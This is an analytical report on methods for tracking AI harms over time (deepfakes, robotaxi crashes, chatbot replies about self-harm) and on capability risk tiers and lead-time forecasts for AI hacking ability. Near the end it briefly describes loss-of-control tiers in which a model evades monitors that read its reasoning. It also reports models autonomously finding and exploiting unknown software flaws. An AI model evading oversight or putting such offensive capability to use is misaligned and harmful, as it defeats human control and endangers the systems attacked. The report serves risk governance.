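A developer that logs its agents' sessions can calculate a rate by dividing unwanted actions by sessions. Researchers who rely on public records must first correct the count and then find a measure of exposure to divide it by. Abraham and colleagues estimate how many recent incidents have yet to reach the database, then adjust for exposure, and finally for media attention. Mengesha and colleagues instead build rough yearly totals of harm and exposure from available figures. Both groups then give each type of harm a label meant to guide the response. The label often depends on the choice of exposure measure, and sometimes on settings that have little to do with the harm.

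### Incidents still on their way to the database

Last month's count is almost always too low, because some of last month's incidents have not reached the database yet. A chart of the raw counts will therefore dip in the most recent months even if incidents have not become less frequent. Epidemiologists have the same problem with infections and correct for it by **nowcasting**, or estimating the present from incomplete reports. The analyst uses past reporting delays to work out what share of incidents normally appears within one month, two months and so on, then divides each recent month's count by the share expected to have appeared by now. If 40% of incidents normally appear within a month and the database holds 8 for last month, the estimate is 8 / 0.4 = 20.

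Reporting delays vary widely between harms. Since 2021, the median deepfake incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) has taken one day to appear, and 97.7% have appeared within four months. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues therefore corrected for these delays in the last four months of the deepfake series and the last six of the car series. They capped the deepfake multiplier at five because a larger correction would magnify the noise in small counts.

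Nowcasting assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. This assumption fails when editors add old cases in bulk, as they did with the Kosovo election videos. A correction based on nearly all cases arriving within four months won't account for one that arrives after two years. Nowcasting also can't recover incidents that nobody ever reports, because analysts learn about delays only from reported incidents.

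### Adjusting for exposure

The simplest way to adjust for exposure is to divide by it. This works badly when incidents are rare, since a month with no incidents gives a rate of zero and a month with one gives a spike. Statisticians instead fit a model to the counts and build exposure into it:

log(expected incidents) = a + b × time + log(exposure)

Taking the exponential of both sides gives a more familiar form:

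expected incidents = exposure × e^(a + b × time)

The part after the multiplication sign is the incident rate. Fitting the model to the data gives a, which sets the starting rate, and b, which sets its growth. The log(exposure) term is an **offset**, meaning its coefficient is fixed at 1. If exposure doubles and the rate stays the same, expected incidents therefore double, so b measures only the growth that exposure doesn't explain. If b is 0.02 and time is in months, the rate is growing by about 2% a month.

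Fixing the coefficient at 1 is a strong assumption. If robotaxis drive twice as many miles, they may well have twice as many crashes. But twice as many free face-swapping programs need not lead to twice as many frauds, because a criminal needs only one.

### How a poor exposure measure reverses the answer

Robotaxi crashes are unusually well recorded, but the counts alone don't show whether driving became more dangerous. US companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to a federal regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, a 1.9-fold rise. To calculate a crash rate, the researchers also needed the vehicles' national mileage, which they had to estimate.

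An industry association had put the total miles ever driven at 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025, but it had no later figure. To estimate the total for the rest of 2025, the researchers scaled up the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, to cover the whole industry, rather than assuming the association's total kept growing by the same number of miles each month. Waymo had announced that it passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026.

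| Method for 2025 | Miles driven in 2025 | Crashes per million miles | Change from 9.4 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the industry's totals | 82 million | 12.5 | Up 32% |
| Scaled up from Waymo's announcements | 187 million | 5.5 | Down 42% |

Both rows use the same crash reports, but one shows the cars getting more dangerous and the other shows them getting safer. The straight line is almost certainly wrong, because Waymo's announcements imply that it drove about 70 million miles in the second half of 2025, which would leave only 12 million for its first half-year and all its competitors. An analyst who hadn't seen those announcements would have had no obvious reason to doubt the line.

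For the larger estimate, the researchers scaled up Waymo's mileage using the average of its share of the industry's miles (49%) and its share of the crash reports (68%). Using the crash share is a weakness because it assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its rivals, which is part of what a crash rate should measure. With the 68% figure alone, the estimate of the industry's mileage would be about 137 million, and the rate would have fallen by a fifth instead of two fifths. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the rate fell, but not by how much.

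### Adjusting for media attention

To allow for changes in press interest, Abraham and colleagues added Google searches for "deepfake" to their model of deepfake incidents:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + c × search interest + log(exposure)

The second time term lets the rate's growth speed up or slow down. A **covariate** is a variable, such as search interest, that an analyst includes to separate its influence from that of the other variables.

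The estimate of c was 0.633, so a rise in searches of one standard deviation (about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale) went with 1.88 times as many recorded incidents. The p-value was 0.121, and the standard error implies a 95% range for this multiplier of about 0.85 to 4.2, so attention might have quadrupled the count or had no effect.

Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because publicity leads to more reports, but serious incidents also lead people to search. If an increase in real fraud made "deepfake" a popular search term, the adjustment would attribute part of that increase to publicity and remove it. Searches also reflect what the public is curious about, which may differ from what journalists cover or what the AIID's editors have time to process.

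The researchers made no such adjustment for self-driving cars because they considered the bursts of coverage after fatal crashes short. Yet they said press coverage hid Cruise's withdrawal from California's roads in the AIID, so a short burst can matter just when the underlying risk changes.

### A question precise enough to answer

Mengesha and colleagues start from a **monitoring question** with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" They call this scheme SORT and adapted it from a template that doctors use for clinical questions. They use it because no dataset can answer a question like "Are chatbots becoming more dangerous?", which doesn't specify who is at risk or what counts as danger.

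The subject and opportunity together define exposure, and the risk event defines harm. Different questions can cover the same problem. For AI-generated investment scams, one could ask how many people lost money or how many fake advertisements appeared. If a question is too narrow, the researchers suggest broadening it. For example, a search for teenagers who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot would find few exact matches but many similar cases, such as those involving adults or people who survived an attempt.

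The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods and grades the evidence for each.

| Grade | How the analyst gets the figure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads it from an authoritative source | Robotaxi crashes |
| 2 | Combines partial sources | Robotaxi miles |
| 3 | Asks experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors |
| 4 | Abstains | Cyberattacks on large banks |

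The final label takes the confidence level of its weakest input, so excellent crash data can't make up for rough mileage data. The analyst abstains if experts can't agree or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding. It keeps readers from mistaking missing data for an absence of harm, and it shows which figures need to be collected.

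Incident databases play a smaller part, supplying a minimum for the number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues use a language model to find the matching entries and estimate how many cases each one covers. These estimates need careful reading because an entry may not describe a single event. In the self-harm question described below, the matching AIID entries implied 2 cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one summarising a statement by OpenAI about its users and the other describing a collection of harmful chatbot characters.

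The OECD's monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, 1 case remained for 2024 and 4 for 2025. The counts still increase in each database, but they are far too small to measure growth. The researchers draw no trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either year, and the AIID had only two for 2024.

### Four trajectory classes

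The directions of exposure and of harm per exposure then place the harm in one of four **trajectory classes**.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | **Mitigating**: keep monitoring in case safeguards fail | **Escalating**: respond urgently and look for causes |
| Exposure falling | **Receding**: carry on with what seems to work | **Concentrating**: protect the people still exposed |

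A harm is Unclassifiable if the analyst can't establish one of the directions. On this grid, robotaxi crashes were Mitigating in 2025. The straight-line mileage would have made them Escalating, and a regulator who followed the labels would have responded urgently because of an arithmetic mistake.

The basic grid and the version that calculates probabilities treat nearly flat trends differently. In the basic grid, a harm with flat exposure and a rising rate is Escalating. In the probability version, a harm is Unclassifiable if either its exposure or its rate changes by about 5% or less. If a product had the same number of users this year as last year but injured twice as many of them, the probability version would therefore label the harm Unclassifiable. The rise in injuries would be just as worrying, so the label should be read alongside the numbers behind it.

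### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is their estimate of how often chatbots mishandle conversations with Americans about suicide or self-harm. Nobody publishes that number, so they had to calculate it from other figures.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), as Mengesha and colleagues quote it, reports that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. A German news report, heise's *ChatGPT*, mistakenly gave 0.15% as a share of conversations. Someone who has 20 conversations in a week and mentions suicide in one of them counts as one affected user out of one, but as one affected conversation out of 20.

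The researchers estimated weekly American chatbot users by taking ChatGPT's weekly users, keeping the roughly 18% who are American, and scaling up for rival chatbots according to ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied the 0.15% to every month and counted one conversation per affected user per week. The first row below shows rough yearly averages derived from their figures.

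| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly US users | 53 million | 158 million |
| Affected users per week (0.15%) | 80,000 | 237,000 |
| Affected conversations per year (× 52) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% |
| Conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Harm grew 1.7-fold while exposure grew threefold, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level (1.7/3). The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right. Because exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, the harm is classed as Mitigating.

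The shares of undesired replies are assumptions based on OpenAI's grading of its successive models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The 33% is the average of those shares, weighted by the number of conversations in each month.

OpenAI's grades come from tests with unusually hard material. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable replies on suicide rose from 77% to 91%, and heise reports that the test used 1,000 critical conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that error rates in its evaluations do not represent average traffic. ChatGPT may well have replied acceptably more often in ordinary conversations about suicide, in which case the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are too high.

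The size of the improvement also depends on the test. The rise from 77% to 91% means that undesired replies fell by about 61%. In the addendum, scores on a test for self-harm intent rose from 87.4% for the August version of GPT-5 to 93.3% for the October version, so errors fell by 47%.

The estimate that exposure tripled is uncertain. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to all 24 months, so their estimate grew only because the number of users grew. But a survey they cite found that twice as many American adults used chatbots for health information in late 2025 as in 2024. If users had also become more willing to confide in a chatbot, exposure would have grown more than threefold.

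Using one set of figures for every chatbot also hides differences between users. Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters and tend to agree with their users. Most of the publicised suicides involved teenagers, who are keen users of such services. If teenagers were assessed separately, the harm could be classified as Escalating for them but Mitigating for users as a whole.

The yearly totals also don't show how harm changed during 2025. Under the researchers' assumptions, undesired replies rose to about 640,000 a month in July, just before the first improved model, and then fell to about 130,000 in December. The December figure is roughly the level of January 2024, when Americans had one seventh as many of these conversations. The yearly total rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but harm was falling steeply by the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that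 their method treats a rise and reversal within a period as a steady change.

### How firm is "Mitigating"?

Mengesha and colleagues attach weights to their labels to show how uncertain the labels are. For the self-harm case, they judged with 95% confidence that each harm figure was right to within a factor of 2 and each exposure figure to within a factor of 1.5. A program draws random values from these ranges many times and classifies each set. Harm per exposure decreases in about 82% of draws and increases in about 14%, and the remaining 4% are too close to classify as either.

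A further adjustment for doubt about the direction of the trend gives the published weights of 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. The program subtracts the 14% from the 82%, treats the resulting 68% as the classifiable share, and divides it between Mitigating and Escalating in their original proportions. The rest becomes Unclassifiable. The 58.6% is a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

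The weights depend on the uncertainty factors, which the researchers estimated roughly, without a formal model of the errors. If the harm figures could be off by a factor of 3 instead of 2, the weights would be about 39% for Mitigating, 49% for Unclassifiable and 12% for Escalating. Unclassifiable would then have the largest weight, even though the central estimates would not change. A factor of 3 is plausible because the share of undesired replies comes from tests of hard conversations.

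The program also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but here they are linked, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies. If they had overestimated the number of users by half, both totals would be too high by half and harm per exposure would still be right. Uncertainty about the number of users therefore affects the rate less than the program calculates, and nearly all the uncertainty in the rate comes from the 60% and the 33%.

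### The six phases

Abraham and colleagues sort harms by how common they are and how they are changing. Their six phases follow the way public health agencies described COVID-19, when case counts were unreliable but governments still had to act. "Endemic" means a harm persists at a stable level instead of coming in outbreaks.

| Phase | Level | Trend over three months |
|---|---|---|
| No Evidenced Occurrence | No incidents recorded | None |
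| Rare Occurrence | Low | Rising |
| Rapid Expansion and Unmitigated | Any | Rising |
| Endemic and Unmitigated | High | Flat or falling |
| Endemic and Mitigated | Medium | Flat or falling |
| Rare and Mitigated | Low | Flat or falling |

The response can depend on the phase. A government might only monitor a harm in one of the first two phases, while a harm in Rapid Expansion or Endemic and Unmitigated would need investigators. A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example from mitigated to unmitigated when a safeguard stops working.

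The classification rules are crude, and the category names can be misleading. A harm that is rare but rising meets the conditions for both Rare Occurrence and Rapid Expansion, so the analyst has to decide which takes priority. The rules also use only the level and trend of incidents, so a harm that became rare because criminals lost interest would still count as Rare and Mitigated.

"Low", "medium" and "high" compare a harm with its own history. The researchers express each month's figure as a number of standard deviations (σ) above or below that harm's average, and set the boundaries between levels separately for each harm. For self-driving cars, a month counts as low below −0.3σ and high above +0.3σ. For deepfakes, the boundaries are +0.14σ and +0.54σ. A harm that injured 10,000 people every month for ten years would be exactly at its average, while one that rose from one case to five could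 be far above its own.

### Deepfakes: one dataset, three labels

Abraham and colleagues applied the scheme to 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers measured exposure by the popularity of the software. They added up the stars that GitHub users had given to eight leading face-swapping and voice-cloning projects and halved each star's weight every 24 months, so that 1,000 stars from two years ago count as 500.

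They fitted the model described above and calculated how far each month's incidents lay above or below its prediction. They then split this series into segments with the algorithm they had used to find turning points in the crash records. It found a lasting rise in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. The deviation averaged +0.43σ over the next 43 months, and the researchers conclude that deepfakes had moved irreversibly from dormant to endemic.

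The label for those 43 months depends on the scheme. In the main text, the researchers use a simplified three-phase version and call the period Endemic Unmitigated. Their full six-phase rules give a different label, and dividing the same series more finely gives another.

| Method | Latest period | Incidents per month | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three segments, three phases | March 2022 – September 2025 | 6.5 | Endemic Unmitigated |
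| Three segments, six phases | March 2022 – September 2025 | 6.5 | Endemic Mitigated |
| Five segments, six phases | February – September 2025 | 13.2 | Rare Mitigated |

The researchers chose "unmitigated" because they found no evidence that any outside measure had lastingly reduced the risk. That judgement is reasonable, but it is their own and does not follow from the rules. The label in the last row is much harder to defend, since it describes the eight months with the most incidents in the dataset as rare.

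Abraham and colleagues attribute this oddity to the growth of the tools. GitHub stars had risen so much that incidents per unit of tool availability were back to normal. They leave open whether the risk had really fallen or tool availability had simply grown faster than incidents. But the growth in stars can't account for the whole rise in incidents. Incidents rose roughly 66-fold, from about 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to 13.2 in 2025, while the exposure index, which the researchers scaled to run from 10 to 100, can rise at most tenfold. Even allowing for rounding, that leaves more than a fivefold increase in incidents per unit of exposure.

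The model's time terms probably absorbed most of the rest. They let the predicted rate rise along a curve, and the researchers classified only departures from that curve. A real, accelerating increase in risk would therefore become part of the curve and largely disappear from the data they classified.

GitHub stars are a doubtful measure of exposure. They record programmers' interest, and making a fake video on a commercial website doesn't add a star. They also don't measure how many people a fake reaches.

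The researchers tested whether their conclusion depended on particular settings. The broad pattern of few incidents before 2022 and many afterwards held, but the date of the break varied. It moved to February 2022 when stars lost half their weight every 6 or 12 months, and a rerun with the original 24-month half-life put it in September 2021. In the five-segment version, the big jump came in January 2023. The 43 months also weren't uniformly elevated, since a separate clustering method placed only 30 of them in its high-risk groups.

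The researchers link the break in March 2022 to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but their own list of software describes Roop as the tool behind an explosion in 2023. The later date fits the raw counts better than the adjusted series, which suggests that the adjustment may have moved the break away from its cause.

Their analysis of policies needs similar caution. They compared the adjusted risk in the three months before and after each of 22 measures. It fell significantly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but did not change significantly after larger measures such as the EU's AI Act. They argue that action by platforms can work where broad frameworks can't reach anonymous users. This is plausible, but the AIID was recording only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in 2020, so the three-month windows before and after TikTok's change would each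 typically have contained one incident or none.

### What each scheme leaves out

The grid uses two growth rates and ignores the absolute level of harm. A harm labelled Mitigating can therefore be large and still growing, as self-harm was when the two years are compared. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a Concentrating harm at a high level may deserve more urgent attention than an Escalating one at a low level. A minister who can fund only one programme should therefore consider the level of harm as well as the label.

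The six phases do include level, but only relative to the harm's own past, so they can't rank two harms by size either. Because they use monthly data and a three-month trend, they respond faster than the grid but are also more sensitive to short-term fluctuations. Abraham and colleagues placed self-driving cars in Rapid Expansion in February 2025 after a delay-corrected count of four incidents, yet they forecast only 0.8 incidents in each of the following months and a return to Endemic and Mitigated. Mengesha and colleagues' yearly comparison smooths out such fluctuations but misses real reversals like the one in self-harm replies.

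The schemes also treat poor evidence differently. The grid has a class for it, whereas the phase rules turn any series of numbers into a phase. This is partly why Abraham and colleagues want experts to make the final decision after seeing the rules' output. A month without entries counts as No Evidenced Occurrence, which a busy official may read as proof of safety despite the researchers' warning that it is not. An analyst could avoid most of these problems by publishing three figures next to any label: the estimated number of cases, the growth in exposure, and the growth in harm per exposure.

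### Why cyberattacks and deepfake scams have no class

Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. In yearly figures from Verizon, a telecoms company, recorded data breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 between the two periods, while those at large firms fell from 117 to 50. The researchers doubt that this fall was real, because the organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year and most of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size. No source recorded which breaches involved AI, so the researchers had to assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks now did.

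Exposure was even harder to measure, because it should include all attempted attacks, and Verizon's data contain hardly any failed ones. Of the incidents it recorded at large financial firms, 87% were breaches in the first period and 96% in the second. Banks probably deal with failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators when data have gone missing. Treating those percentages as success rates would therefore overstate how often attacks on large banks succeed.

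US figures suggest, though only indirectly, that deepfake investment scams are growing. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of every kind rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Only 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the true number is probably higher because victims often can't tell whether a video was fake. An older survey also suggests that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer bureau. The FBI had no comparable section on AI the year before, so its reports can't show how much AI-related complaints grew.

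The class here depends on the denominator. About 249 million American adults use the internet, and that number has hardly changed since 2023. Dividing complaints by it would show harm per exposure rising by about half, which is Escalating on the basic grid. Mengesha and colleagues think the right denominator is the number of attempted scams, which they suspect grew faster than the number of victims. If so, harm per attempt fell as people learned to recognise fakes, and the class would be Mitigating. They had no reliable count of attempts, so they abstained from assigning a class.

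Exposure data is also missing for harms other than crime. The researchers also abstained on wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, because state and local police don't systematically record how often they search for a face. Police could easily count those searches. Nobody can count every scam or cyberattack, but banks and online platforms block many attempts and could publish how many. If a few of them kept the same filters for two years, their totals would show roughly how fast attempts were growing, which is all the grid needs for exposure.

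## How do capability levels and growth rates place a model in a risk tier?

Trajectory classes are based on past harm, so developers instead place a new model in a risk tier by comparing its test results with capability thresholds. Most published thresholds depend only on the model's level of ability. The growth rate also matters, because safeguards take months to build and a fast-improving ability can cross a threshold before they are ready. In 2026, AI hacking ability grew faster than two successive estimates by the UK government's testers.

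### The main tier systems

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches **High** if it makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and **Critical** if it opens an unprecedented one. Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Ability | High | Critical |
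|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without people, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
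| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or sustains AI progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI dropped its earlier Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its decisions.

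To place a model in a risk tier, OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. If the result is unclear, it can ask outside experts to attack the model or run laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tie stronger security and release controls to capability thresholds. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds separate help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

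Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, sort models into green, yellow and red zones. The "yellow line" marks an early warning and the "red line" an intolerable outcome. Developers can release green-zone models routinely while monitoring them, but must add protections and control access in the yellow zone, and suspend development or release in the red zone. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models available by July 2025 and found that none were in the red zone and none had crossed the yellow line for hacking.

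The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets each developer word its own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and defined by capability, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. Developers that sign the Code must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary for the EU Code and California's law. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May 2026 as an application of the Preparedness Framework, which stays in force. The new framework's Tiers 2 and 3 for hacking and for biological weapons closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, with a Tier 1 below them. It also has tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI describes as largely exploratory. In the highest of these, a model could evade human control without monitors reliably noticing,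 even if they read its written reasoning. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing before release.

### Which systems take growth into account?

| System | Tiers | Role of growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | Forecasts can start work on safeguards early; one self-improvement criterion is a rate |
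| Anthropic, chemical and biological | CB-1, CB-2 | None in the thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Alert thresholds below each level allow for progress between tests |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Green, yellow, red | None in the zones, though the yellow line gives a warning |
| EU Code | Defined by each developer | Developers estimate when they will pass the next tier |

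OpenAI defines a tier by a rate of change only in its self-improvement criterion. It can apply this criterion only after several months of rapid progress, and calls it a lagging indicator. If AI research ran at five times the 2024 pace for four months before OpenAI declared the threshold crossed, developers would by then have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI pairs the criterion with a leading indicator, the arrival of an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

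For the other abilities, growth affects when OpenAI starts preparing safeguards, not which tier a model is in. It begins once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. It also treats models with extreme caution if it forecasts that they will reach Critical. The framework doesn't specify how likely a crossing must be or how far ahead to look, so two careful managers could start preparing a year apart and both be following it.

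Google DeepMind sets each alert threshold at a test score below a critical capability level, to flag a model that might reach that level before the next round of tests. The threshold should be lower when models are improving faster. The yellow line in the Chinese system also comes before a more serious boundary, but it is defined by a lesser threat, not by how soon a model might reach that boundary. A fast-improving series of models could cross both the yellow line and the more serious boundary between two tests.

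The EU Code contains the most direct request for a date. OpenAI's public tier tables include no dates, though the document only summarizes what the company prepares for the Code.

### Calculating the lead time

If an ability doubles at a steady pace, the time left before it reaches a threshold is:

lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left before the threshold. Suppose a developer measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete alone, where length is the time a human expert would need. Its model can do 1-hour tasks and its threshold is 8 hours. Three doublings remain, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8.

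The developer has to compare this lead time with the time it needs to respond, which includes both the interval between tests and the time needed to build safeguards. The interval counts because a model could cross the threshold the day after passing a test. With tests every 6 months and safeguards that take 12 months to build, the developer needs 18 months of lead time.

| Doubling time | Lead time | Compared with the 18 months needed | Result |
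|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 6 months to spare | Stay in the current tier |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | 4 months short | Move to the higher tier now |

The two rows differ only in growth rate, so today's model is no more dangerous in the second row than in the first. The developer could therefore start building the higher tier's safeguards immediately and wait before restricting current users.

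The same formula can give an alert threshold, the level at which work has to begin:

alert threshold = threshold / 2^(time needed / doubling time)

The alert threshold is about 1 hour 41 minutes with a doubling time of 8 months, but 34 minutes with a doubling time of 4.7 months. The 1-hour model is above the threshold only with the shorter doubling time. An alert threshold that was sensible last year can therefore be far too high this year, even if the danger is the same.

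An error in the capability level changes the lead time by the same amount however far away the threshold is. If the model can really do 2-hour tasks, one doubling has already happened, and the lead time is 8 or 4.7 months shorter, depending on the doubling time used. But an error in the doubling time itself matters more when the threshold is far off. Using 8 months instead of 4.7 overstates the lead time by ten months when three doublings remain, and by less than two months when only half a doubling remains.

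### Two doubling times for hacking

Both doubling times come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 systems, covering chemistry and biology as well as hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute measures growth in hacking ability.

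AISI gives models a set of self-contained hacking problems, such as working out how a program works and exploiting a flaw in it. It has timed human experts on more than a third of these problems and uses experts' time estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates to calculate an 80% **time horizon**, the length of task that the model would complete four times out of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the leading models over time.

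In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months for growth since late 2024. The later figure didn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In the example above, that range gives lead times of about 12 to 15 months, which is too short for a developer that needs 18.

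AISI found similar growth in results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks. These tasks overlap with hacking but cover a wider range of skills. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Because the two organisations use different tasks, the similar growth is some evidence that AISI's choice of problems didn't create the trend.

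Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. Six problems in the set would take an expert more than eight hours each, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. AISI couldn't yet tell whether the improvement was a single jump or the start of faster growth.

Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes shows how large such a surprise can be. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at AISI's first estimate and 23 months at its second. Yet AISI published Mythos Preview's results about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the error, because Mythos Preview belongs to a more powerful class of model than Sonnet. But developers forecasting when dangerous abilities will arrive also have to allow for more powerful classes.

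One way to do so is to subtract a margin from the number of doublings. If a new model might jump two doublings at once, the developer in the example should count on only one of the remaining three. Its lead time would then be 8 months at the slower rate and 4.7 months at the faster one. Both are less than 18 months, so the choice between AISI's two estimates would no longer affect the decision.

### When the tests become too easy

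AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This makes models from different years comparable but understates what the newer ones can do, since they benefit most from extra tokens. Without the limit, the leading models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, the upper ends of the estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are very uncertain, because the longest problem in the set takes 12 hours.

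A developer should therefore measure growth with a fixed token budget, but the current capability level should reflect what a determined attacker could get from the model with as many tokens as they could afford. Using a capped score as the current level in the lead-time formula would make the threshold look further away than it is.

AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a long attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range, a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. An earlier version had not completed both. A company that tests only when it launches a new model could miss an improvement like this one. The ranges don't show how a model would perform against a well-protected organisation, because the simulated networks had no active defences and the model started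 with access to them.

OpenAI reached the same ceiling in its own tests when its model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

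In December 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that is harder for models to max out. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants shared capability thresholds based on **perplexity**, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Before a model passed each threshold, its developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

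Perplexity changes gradually as models improve, which would suit a calculation of lead time. But a risk tier is meant to reflect what a model could help someone do, and no simple rule converts better text prediction into an ability to attack a power grid. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

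### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

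The evidence for the rating came partly from experts who tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both, and combined the browser flaws into an attack that let it run commands on a computer once the user opened a file. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI describes only these two, so the rating still required judgement.

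If the time horizon for hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 2.8-fold in seven months. If it doubled every 8 months, it would grow only 1.8-fold. Nobody can check which rate better predicted the crossing, because OpenAI doesn't define High and Critical as time horizons. AISI warns that its trend doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. To use the formula, a developer would first have to decide which time horizon corresponds to each tier, for example by finding out which tasks a model must complete before it can break into a hardened system.

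Events in August suggest that some of the safeguards were not ready in time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of the company's latest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Many tasks involving Astra stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and estimated that its monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

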